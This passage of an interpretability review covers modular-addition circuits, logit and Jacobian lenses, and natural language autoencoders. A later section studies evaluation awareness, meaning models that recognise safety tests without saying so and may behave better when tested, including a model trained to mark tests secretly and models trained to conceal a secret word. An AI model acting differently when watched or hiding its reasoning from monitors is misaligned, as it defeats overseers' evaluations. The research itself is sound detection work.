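Their evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three trials, but it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals every time. The researchers call this clear evidence of fracture, meaning that different mechanisms add different kinds of object. But a single adding mechanism would make the same mistake if an earlier step passed it the wrong number of geese. GPT-4 answered both questions correctly, but as the researchers point out,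 that doesn't show whether it uses one mechanism or several. One way to help settle this would be to find the activations that a model uses to add pencils, change them, and check whether its sums of chickens change too.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is another task with few enough inputs to check them all. Numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and found that networks with perfect accuracy could use different methods.

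Both methods begin by placing the numbers around a circle. With a modulus of 12, the number *a* goes at the angle *ka*, where *k* = 2π/12, or 30°. The Clock method adds the two angles, so 8 (240°) and 6 (180°) give 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. To add angles, a network has to multiply coordinates:

$$\cos(k(a+b)) = \cos(ka)\cos(kb) - \sin(ka)\sin(kb)$$

The attention block can provide this multiplication. The Pizza method needs only an average. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle also gives 420°. The logits for a candidate answer *c* are

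$$\text{Clock: } \cos(k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } |\cos(k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza logit is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

| Sum | Correct answer | Its Clock logit | Its Pizza logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 7 + 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

For 8 + 6, both methods rank 2 first. But for 7 + 1, the Pizza method gives every candidate a logit of 0, so none ranks first. The numbers 7 and 1 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The numbers 8 and 2 have the same midpoint, although their sum is 10 rather than 8.

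#### Why one circle isn't enough

A network can reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. On a circle with frequency *f*, each number is *f* places after the previous one, so *k* becomes 2π*f* divided by the modulus. With a modulus of 11, two numbers that differ by 5 have a Pizza factor of 0.14 at frequency 1 and 0.96 at frequency 2. For numbers that differ by 3, the factor is 0.65 at frequency 1 and 0.14 at frequency 2. The network adds the logits from all its circles, so one circle can compensate where another's factor is small.

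The Clock method also benefits from using several circles. With a modulus of 59 and a single circle, the correct answer has a logit of 1 and its nearest rival has 0.994, so a tiny error could change the result. Zhong and colleagues found the frequencies 3, 17 and 44 in a Pizza network. Adding ideal Clock logits at those three frequencies gives the correct answer a logit of 3 and its nearest rival about 1.94.

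In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus roughly doubles the number needed. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically.

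#### What a plot of the logits adds

Zhong and colleagues' two main networks get every sum right, so plots of their correct and incorrect answers would be identical. The researchers instead plotted the logit of the correct answer for every pair of inputs, with one row for each value of *a* − *b*. In the Pizza network, the logit was nearly constant within a row but changed between rows, as the formula predicts. The Clock network showed no such pattern.

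They summarised the plot with a score called distance irrelevance, which is the typical spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs. A score near 0 means that the difference between the two numbers largely determines the logit. They also measured whether a small change to one number's embedding affects the logits in the same way as the same change to the other's, as it should if the network only averages the embeddings.

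| | Pizza network | Clock network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the two embeddings' effects (1 = the same) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Distance irrelevance is computed from the logits alone, so a more detailed map of the outputs can distinguish networks that an accuracy plot can't. For the skulls, a more detailed map wasn't possible within the image frame, because the researchers had already compared the full output at every pixel.

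Zhong and colleagues could also change which method networks used by blending learned attention with fixed attention, which treats all positions alike. Networks tended to use the Clock method when their attention was mostly learned and the Pizza method when it was mostly fixed. Wider networks needed more learned attention to use the Clock method.

Many networks fitted neither description. Among transformers with perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6–12% of those with two to four layers passed the researchers' strict test for circles. The embeddings of the others formed lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left unexplained. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), however, describes circles as a robust finding across studies of modular addition, so how common they are may depend on the training set-up and on how strictly researchers define a circle.

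### When the logits point to the wrong method

A plot of the logits can also mislead, because logits can fit the Clock formula even when the network doesn't multiply its inputs. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks with fixed attention, which average their inputs as the Pizza method requires. The full logits of these networks were still closer to the Clock formula, because the networks had extra circles at twice each main frequency, which compensated for pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the main circle.

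Yip and colleagues also explained how the feed-forward block doubles the midpoint's angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in a particular direction φ and adds to the logits a wave shifted by 2φ. If the directions are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi)\big]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

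Each neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and acts like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. In the main network, the output shift was almost exactly twice the input shift (R² above 0.99), and the pattern held in another 150 transformers. This is much stronger evidence about the method than the logits alone, because it comes from the weights that carry out the computation.

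### One algorithm or two?

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder is shared by a set of numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

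Neurons can pick out similar groups of numbers. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so a neuron that follows it responds equally to 0, 6 and 12. With a modulus of 67, no group is exact, but the neuron's responses to 0, 6 and 12 are still 1, 0.996 and 0.98. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and adding the logits from all the frequencies favours the number that is in the right group every time.

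They found this structure in transformers with either kind of attention and in simpler networks without attention. Across a wide range of training settings, they could replace neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. They compare the result to two programmers implementing the same search procedure with different data structures, which produces different compiled programs.

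The weakness of this argument is that any network that adds up suitable waves at several frequencies would fit the shared plan, whether it multiplies its inputs or averages them. McCracken and colleagues place the plan at the first level of a framework associated with the vision scientist David Marr, which separates what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how its physical parts carry out the solution. If that is right, Clock and Pizza could still be different ways of adding.

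Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the neurons by frequency, and plotted the inputs to one group in each network. If a network had already added the angles, the points would form a circle. In both networks, the points filled a disc, as they would if the network had added the two embeddings. Two principal components accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

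They then compared where neurons respond most strongly across 703 trained networks. The results for learned and fixed attention were almost indistinguishable. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side, the points instead formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The researchers treat the disc as a flattened torus, so they count both as one family.

The disc is good evidence that the supposed Clock network uses a method much closer to Pizza than Zhong and colleagues believed. The extra circles that Yip and colleagues found may explain how such a network still produces Clock-like logits. But the disc doesn't explain why changes to the two embeddings had such different effects in the Clock network. Learned attention might be the cause, because changing one number can also change how much weight the network gives to the other. Researchers could check this by holding the attention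 weights fixed and repeating the measurement.

### When does a difference count?

Comparing raw weights can make two networks look different when they work the same way. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every step of the computation the same. Comparing only final answers can miss real differences, such as the one between a network that adds modulo 59 and one that has memorised all 3,481 sums.

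*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) suggests a standard between these extremes. Many representations are equivalent if they only have to produce the same outputs, but fewer are if they must also respond in the same way to interventions. The two skull networks produce the same picture, but they don't meet the stricter requirement because comparable changes to their weights have very different effects on it.

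By this standard, the answer also depends on which interventions matter. The two networks of Zhong and colleagues are interchangeable for a researcher who only wants sums modulo 59, but not for one who wants to shrink them. If the researcher keeps only three circles in each, one network still gets every sum right, while the other gets about one in twelve wrong.

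## What do tools that translate activations into words show?

A probe can detect only a property that a researcher chose in advance. Newer tools turn a hidden activation into words and need no labels for any particular property. One such tool revealed the word "halfway" in the activations of a model that was counting to five, a word that nobody is likely to train a probe for. The simplest of these tools start from a hidden activation, as a decoded map does, but use the model's own weights to read it out, as an output map does.

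### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the unembedding, normally used only on the final hidden activation, to an activation from an earlier layer. The result is the word the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026) applies the logit lens to a Google Gemma 3 model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At first the lens gives vague continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

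The logit lens works poorly in early layers because later layers change the format of the information. Suppose the final activation has two entries, the logits for "spider" and "table". If an early layer stores "spider" as (0, 4), and later layers turn this into (4, 0), the logit lens will decode the early layer as "table".

A variant called the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. But according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the readout tends to show the answer in place of the intermediate steps. For example, if signs of a spider usually lead to the output "eight", the correction can learn to translate those signs as "eight", so the readout never shows "spider".

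### The Jacobian lens

The same paper introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which replaces the trained correction with a measured effect. Slightly changing one entry of an activation also changes the final activations at that position and later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one number for each pair of changed and affected entries. Multiplying it by the unembedding gives the effect on every word's logit.

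In a single prompt, these effects mix what an activation generally makes the model say with what it happens to do there. The researchers therefore average over many prompts. These invented numbers show the effect of adding 1 to one entry:

| Prompt | Change in the logit for "spider" | Change in the logit for "the" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | −5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 0 |

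The effects on "the" are larger but cancel out, so the J-lens associates this entry with "spider". For each layer ℓ, the full average is

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; s \le t}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial h_s}$$

Here *h<sub>s</sub>* is the activation at layer ℓ and position *s*, where the change happens, and *f<sub>t</sub>* is the final activation at position *t*, which is the same position or a later one. The researchers used 1,000 prompts. To read an activation *h* from layer ℓ, they compute

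$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

where *W<sub>U</sub>* is the unembedding and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before it. They then list the words with the highest scores. If *J* is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the formula gives the logit lens. In the two-entry example, *J* would swap the entries, and the middle layer would correctly read "spider". On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, well before the logit lens did.

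In the paper's introductory example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply." The model just counted to five, but the lists from its middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the lists switched to the next word of the answer.

"Halfway" and "done" are good evidence that the activations tracked progress through the task. The words about introspection are weaker evidence, because the prompt had brought up the subject. The researchers found that mentioning a concept can bring it into the lists almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it. A better example is a model that copied a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2, as instructed. The lists showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

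### Does the model use the words on the list?

Ten words at each of 25 layers and 100 positions make 25,000 words, so a reader can always find a few that seem meaningful. Researchers can guard against this by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. In a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they swapped one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and so on, the answer matched the new country in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. The directions clearly affect the answers, but even the stronger swap fails about half the time.

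Other experiments show that the J-lens finds only one form of the information. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes giving the model a passage in Spanish and swapping its internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". The model then answered French when asked to name the language, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so some other representation of the language must have controlled the writing.

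The researchers compare the contents of the lists to a global workspace. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that many parts of the brain can use. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the result a landmark in consciousness research. They consider the averaging the central step of the method, because it separates what the model could report in general from what happens to affect its output in one context.

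They also point out that the model, unlike the brain, has no recurrent loops within one pass through its layers, no body and no lasting memory of events. The J-lens typically finds about 25 active words at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. But several words can describe aspects of the same idea, so the number of words is a poor measure of how much the model is keeping track of. A later analysis suggested about six ideas in total.

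An experiment inspired by one of their proposed tests shows that a word's role can depend on the layer. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was then told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when told to, but the model wrongly said "France" about five times as often when told to name a different country. The word list would include "France" at both the earlier and later layers, although the model used the information differently.

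### What the word lists leave out

The J-lens has one direction for each token, so it shows "prompt injection" (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions) as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by building a direction from a whole candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation. Even a list of phrases doesn't show how the concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model that is counting a spider's legs or from one that is reading about eight spiders.

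Some of the J-lens's lists make no sense to readers, and in roughly the first third of the layers most of them are noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the J-lens can't read their format. A single average effect only crudely approximates what dozens of layers do, and early layers have the most computation after them. The average may also favour effects on what the model says soon over effects on what it says later. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the J-lens mathematically in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* and conclude that it mainly reflects a few concepts the model may express soon.

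A model's activations may contain information even when the J-lens doesn't list the word for it. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) compared the J-lens with linear probes on two models that were reasoning about how to move through a grid. The task was to predict which of four directions each model would choose if it had to answer at once. The J-lens's highest-ranked direction word was right 27% of the time for one model and 33% for the other, where guessing gives 25%. Linear probes at the same layers reached 80% and 50% on the positions where the J-lens gave the most probability to words about direction. The probes did worse at random positions, so the J-lens was good at finding positions with information about the direction, but it couldn't read the direction itself.

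### Describing an activation in sentences

A natural language autoencoder writes a short description instead of a list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make one from two modified copies of the model they want to study:

1. The verbalizer receives a single activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a few sentences about it.
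2. The reconstructor receives only those sentences and produces an activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

If *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is R² applied to whole activations. For three Claude models, it reached 0.6–0.8.

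This objective doesn't require readable text. Without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on summaries of the text before each activation. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write these summaries by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. With this training alone, the tool explained 0.3–0.4 of the variance, and a penalty in later training kept the verbalizer close to the style it had learned. Some of what sounds like insight into the model may therefore be Claude's idea of how a language model thinks. The researchers acknowledge that this step adds unknown biases.

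#### From rabbit to mouse

To test the descriptions, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions back into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other endings were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

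Adding a direction built from a text about mice might just make the model more likely to say "mouse". A second edit avoids this problem because neither of the words it swapped was a possible answer. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made odd answers much more common. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

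Both edits show that the reconstructor can turn a sentence into a direction that affects the model. They are weaker evidence that the original description was correct, because the reconstructor might produce a useful "mouse" direction from any text in which a mouse replaces a rabbit. A good control would make the same edit to a description of an unrelated activation and test whether it works equally well.

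#### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements about the model's input text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a source that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

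Even an unreliable description can lead to a discovery that researchers can confirm in another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as though the user's first language were Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

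### What makes a description true?

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation. Suppose a model had only two activations, one for texts about spiders and one for texts about ants. If the verbalizer always wrote "This is about Paris" for the first and "This is about Rome" for the second, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild both perfectly, so the share of variance explained would be 1 even though both descriptions were false.

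Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information is mostly in the meaning rather than the exact wording. But a code that used "This is about the French capital" would pass that test too. The preparation on summaries makes such an extreme code unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular claim is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately instead of scoring the description as a whole.

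Changing how these tools are trained can reduce false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) have the reconstructor predict the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of a single best guess. In three model families, this limited the growth of false claims during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for true claims about the text and a penalty for false ones. Using this method briefly at the end of training improved accuracy, but using it throughout made the descriptions vague. The method also can't check claims about what the model is "thinking", since the text doesn't contain the answer.

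#### Tests with known answers

A true description of an activation may still contain nothing that couldn't be learned from the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier tools by giving the describing model the original text instead of the activation, and the model did just as well on some tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model given the full text would probably do well on most of their tests.

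Bazzani and Mossing therefore looked for facts that a model couldn't report from the text. They asked Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, the period of a piece of prose, and the native language of someone writing in English. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text. The verbalizer received only the activations, so the activations must have contained information that was missing from Qwen's direct answers.

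Models trained to conceal a secret word also let researchers check these descriptions against a known answer. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of the trained version and described the difference in words. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models.

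These tests also show that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to a description's usefulness. Details that help rebuild an activation can displace the ones an auditor needs. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, all the scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the historical period of a text and the method behind a mathematical answer.

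### Does the model treat a prompt as a test?

Developers want to know whether a model recognises safety tests, because it might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. The model's own comments are an unreliable guide. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, the newer version identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for the older one. But it volunteered that it was being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the older one.

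Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where a model recognized a test without saying so. They described the activations at 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any description mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test itself. But if only 0.1% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, that alone would make about 5% of responses count. In ordinary coding sessions, 4% of responses counted.

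The researchers had no record of what the model had recognised, so they checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they rewrote prompts to look more realistic and rose when they added a direction associated with testing. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of artificial wording or exam-like formatting would respond in the same way. The results show that something in the activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that it is a belief about being tested.

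#### Probes and the model's own words

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared a linear probe for test awareness with what six open models wrote. At the best layer, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. Another language model graded the responses from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0.

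The two measures agree on average but not prompt by prompt. All the models had some internal distinction and wrote at least a few comments, and in the Olmo models both signals became stronger after fine-tuning on example responses. But across prompts, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the grade was below 0.19 at every layer of every model. In four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was lower than the best one from random directions.

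A low correlation was partly inevitable. If only 5% of responses score above 0, even a probe that ranked all those responses first would have a rank correlation of about 0.38. All 1,000 prompts also came from one honesty test, so they lacked the contrast between tests and ordinary conversations that the probe was meant to detect. The comparison with random directions is more convincing because the same limits applied to the random directions.

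Adding the probe's direction to the activations still raised the average grade, by 0.2 to 1.5 points depending on the model. A direction can therefore influence what a model writes without predicting which prompts will make it comment. The internal signal may usually be too weak to produce a comment, much as a margin can vary without changing the answer.

#### Building an answer key

Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. Whether the symbol appears depends on more than a question's format. On a set of general-knowledge questions, it appeared in 99.7% of answers, but in only 0.1% when the instructions said they were not an evaluation.

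They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. They built their tools from the original model, so that none of them could learn what the symbol meant. These are the AUCs for the best version of each on four sets of prompts:

| Tool | Ordinary chats | Reasoning problems | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
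| Linear probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| J-lens | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Activation oracle | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about an activation. None of the tools was reliable across all four sets. These scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of ten probes and the best of 22 ways to score the J-lens lists. The reasoning problems were unusually easy to classify, since the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97.

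The symbol is an imperfect answer key. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test questions, but not on those where that model had suspected that someone was testing its behaviour. The extra training may also have changed the activations in ways that disadvantage tools built from the original model. Donnelly and colleagues didn't try a natural language autoencoder. Running one on this model would show whether the autoencoder's descriptions mention a test on the prompts that produce the symbol.

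## How should researchers choose between the two kinds of evidence?

The choice depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A company that only needs correct answers to geography questions can test a model by asking it such questions, but a researcher who wants to know how the model finds the answers has to examine its activations. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to state exactly what they want to measure before they pick a method. The paper uses a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that separates the questions of whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a change would have made a difference in one particular case.

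One example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from the activations at some layer, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer produces refusals, because something earlier in the network might cause both the activation pattern and the refusal. If they edit the activations and the model refuses more often, they can conclude that the edit causes refusals on the prompts they tested. The model may also have other mechanisms for refusing, and the edit may fail on new attempts to trick the model.

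### Matching claims to evidence

The same approach works for the claims that researchers most often make about what a network has learned:

| Claim | Least evidence it needs | Commonest false inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model can answer X | Correct answers to new questions in several wordings, with a better score than guessing or always giving the same answer | It answers wrongly, so it hasn't learned X |
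| X is decodable | A probe that beats a simple baseline and a control task on held-out items | The model uses X |
| The model uses X | An edit to X that changes the output as predicted, and a control edit that doesn't | The model normally depends on X |
| It has a coherent model of the domain | Answers that agree with one another over long sequences and in unfamiliar situations | Its next moves are legal, so its model is coherent |
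| It works by algorithm A | Measurements or edits of steps where A and its rivals predict different results | Its outputs fit A, so it uses A |

Each of these inferences has a counterexample. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 logic problems, but its margins ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. A probe could decode information about the start of phrases from BERT's final activations, but removing that information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Editing Othello-GPT's internal board state late in a game changed its moves, even though the network often computed the legal moves before the whole board. The taxi network trained on shortest routes almost always chose legal turns, but only 8% of its routes were valid after random detours replaced 10% of the turns. Some networks that add by averaging their inputs, as the Pizza method does, have logits closer to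 the Clock formula.

A probe of a model's hidden states can't show that its answers agree with one another, so decoding isn't simply a stronger test than examining outputs. But outputs alone rarely reveal the algorithm that produced them. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. Only a magnet reveals the difference.

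### Does a world model have to be inside the network?

People argue most about whether a network has learned a coherent model, partly because they disagree about what a world model is. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term covers video generators and learned simulators, and some would even apply it to a policy (a rule for choosing actions).

In their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues define one by what is inside the network. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by camera. The world *w* is the real living room, and the world model is a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. The network contains this model if

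$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

Here α is the camera, which turns the room into an input, and *f*<sub>1</sub> is the network up to some layer. *g* is a readout, such as a linear probe, and φ is the rule for marking the robot's true position on the plan. Both *g* and φ have to be simple, because a complicated enough readout could produce a floor plan from almost anything. In practice the two sides only have to match approximately.

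Several further conditions exclude trivial cases:

- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function of the input gives the same result.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function of the output does.
- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, so that editing it has predictable effects.
- It is *local* if all this holds only for some inputs, which Li and colleagues suspect is the best anyone can hope for in a general-purpose model.

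By these conditions, the belief states in Mess3 don't count as emergent, because a simple function of the next-token probabilities also gives them. Those in RRXOR do, because different belief states can have the same next-token probabilities. Li and colleagues say that more work is needed to show that Gurnee and Tegmark's map is learned, since counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. Barenholtz's later comparison with static word embeddings is work of this kind, and it showed that some of the map, but not all of it, was available from simple word statistics.

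Their main argument for looking inside a network is that a lookup table can also produce accurate outputs. A program could predict every board in noughts and crosses by storing all possible sequences of moves, and they think it would be unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

#### The case for behaviour

People who favour behavioural tests can reply that a lookup table fails on cases it doesn't store, so researchers should test generalisation directly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give the best argument for this view in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions, and that researchers can recover those predictions from its choices alone.

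Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. A researcher asks the agent to choose between two goals for the next ten pulls, either that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times. A perfect agent would choose "more than 6" over "at most 6", but "at most 7" over "more than 7". From where it switches, the researcher can infer that the agent puts the probability at about 0.7, without looking inside it.

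If the true probability of some outcome is *P* and the recovered one is *P̂*, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here *n* is the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle, and δ measures how far its success rate falls short of the best possible one. With *P* = 0.5, a perfect agent (δ = 0) that handles 51 steps must encode the probability to within 0.1. An agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect one (δ = 0.5) must handle 101 steps for the same guarantee to hold.

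The theorem also shows that behaviour can reveal an agent's estimate of a probability only roughly. With *P* = 0.01 and *n* = 51, the bound is 0.02, so even a perfect agent might treat a 1% risk as anything from 0 to 3%. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate goals can choose the best next step every time without revealing anything about the probabilities, which is why tests of next moves are such weak evidence.

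The proof assumes that the agent sees its whole environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions, but the world models recovered from randomised agents are less accurate. *LLM world models are mental* (2025) applies this kind of behavioural test to language models, giving them problems about mechanical systems, and concludes from the answers that their use of world models is brittle.

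Li and colleagues could object that the theorem concerns only the information in the agent's choices, so a large enough lookup table would satisfy it too. That is true, but the two papers' definitions also differ. Li and colleagues require the network to represent the current state of the world, while Richens and colleagues require it to predict what each action will do. Both matter, because the taxi network trained on random walks used a good internal map but still made illegal turns on long journeys. A taxi company should care more about the illegal turns, but a researcher trying to fix them would need to know that the map was mostly sound.

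### Does understanding require the right organisation?

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that current models pass the Turing test and many other behavioural tests associated with sophisticated human thought, so this disagreement is no longer hypothetical. *Beyond World Models* (2025) asks whether even a network that tracks states and the transitions between them would have human-like understanding.

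Beckmann and Queloz argue that internal organisation matters. Their starting point is Blockhead, an imaginary machine described by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981, which seems intelligent only because it looks up every reply in a gigantic table. To rule this out for language models, they connect three levels of understanding to mechanisms that researchers can find:

- Conceptual understanding is a single internal feature that links many descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to text in several languages and to pictures. When researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.
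- Understanding the state of the world means linking such features into facts and updating them, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
- Principled understanding is a compact procedure that replaces many memorised cases.

Their example of principled understanding is a small transformer trained to add modulo 113. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers switched off parts of the network at different points in training and showed that a general method had formed alongside the memorised answers and eventually replaced them. Researchers still disagree about how such networks add, but their accounts all describe a compact procedure. The example supports both sides. Testing the network on new sums was enough to show that it had stopped relying on memory, but researchers had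 to look inside it to find out what it did instead.

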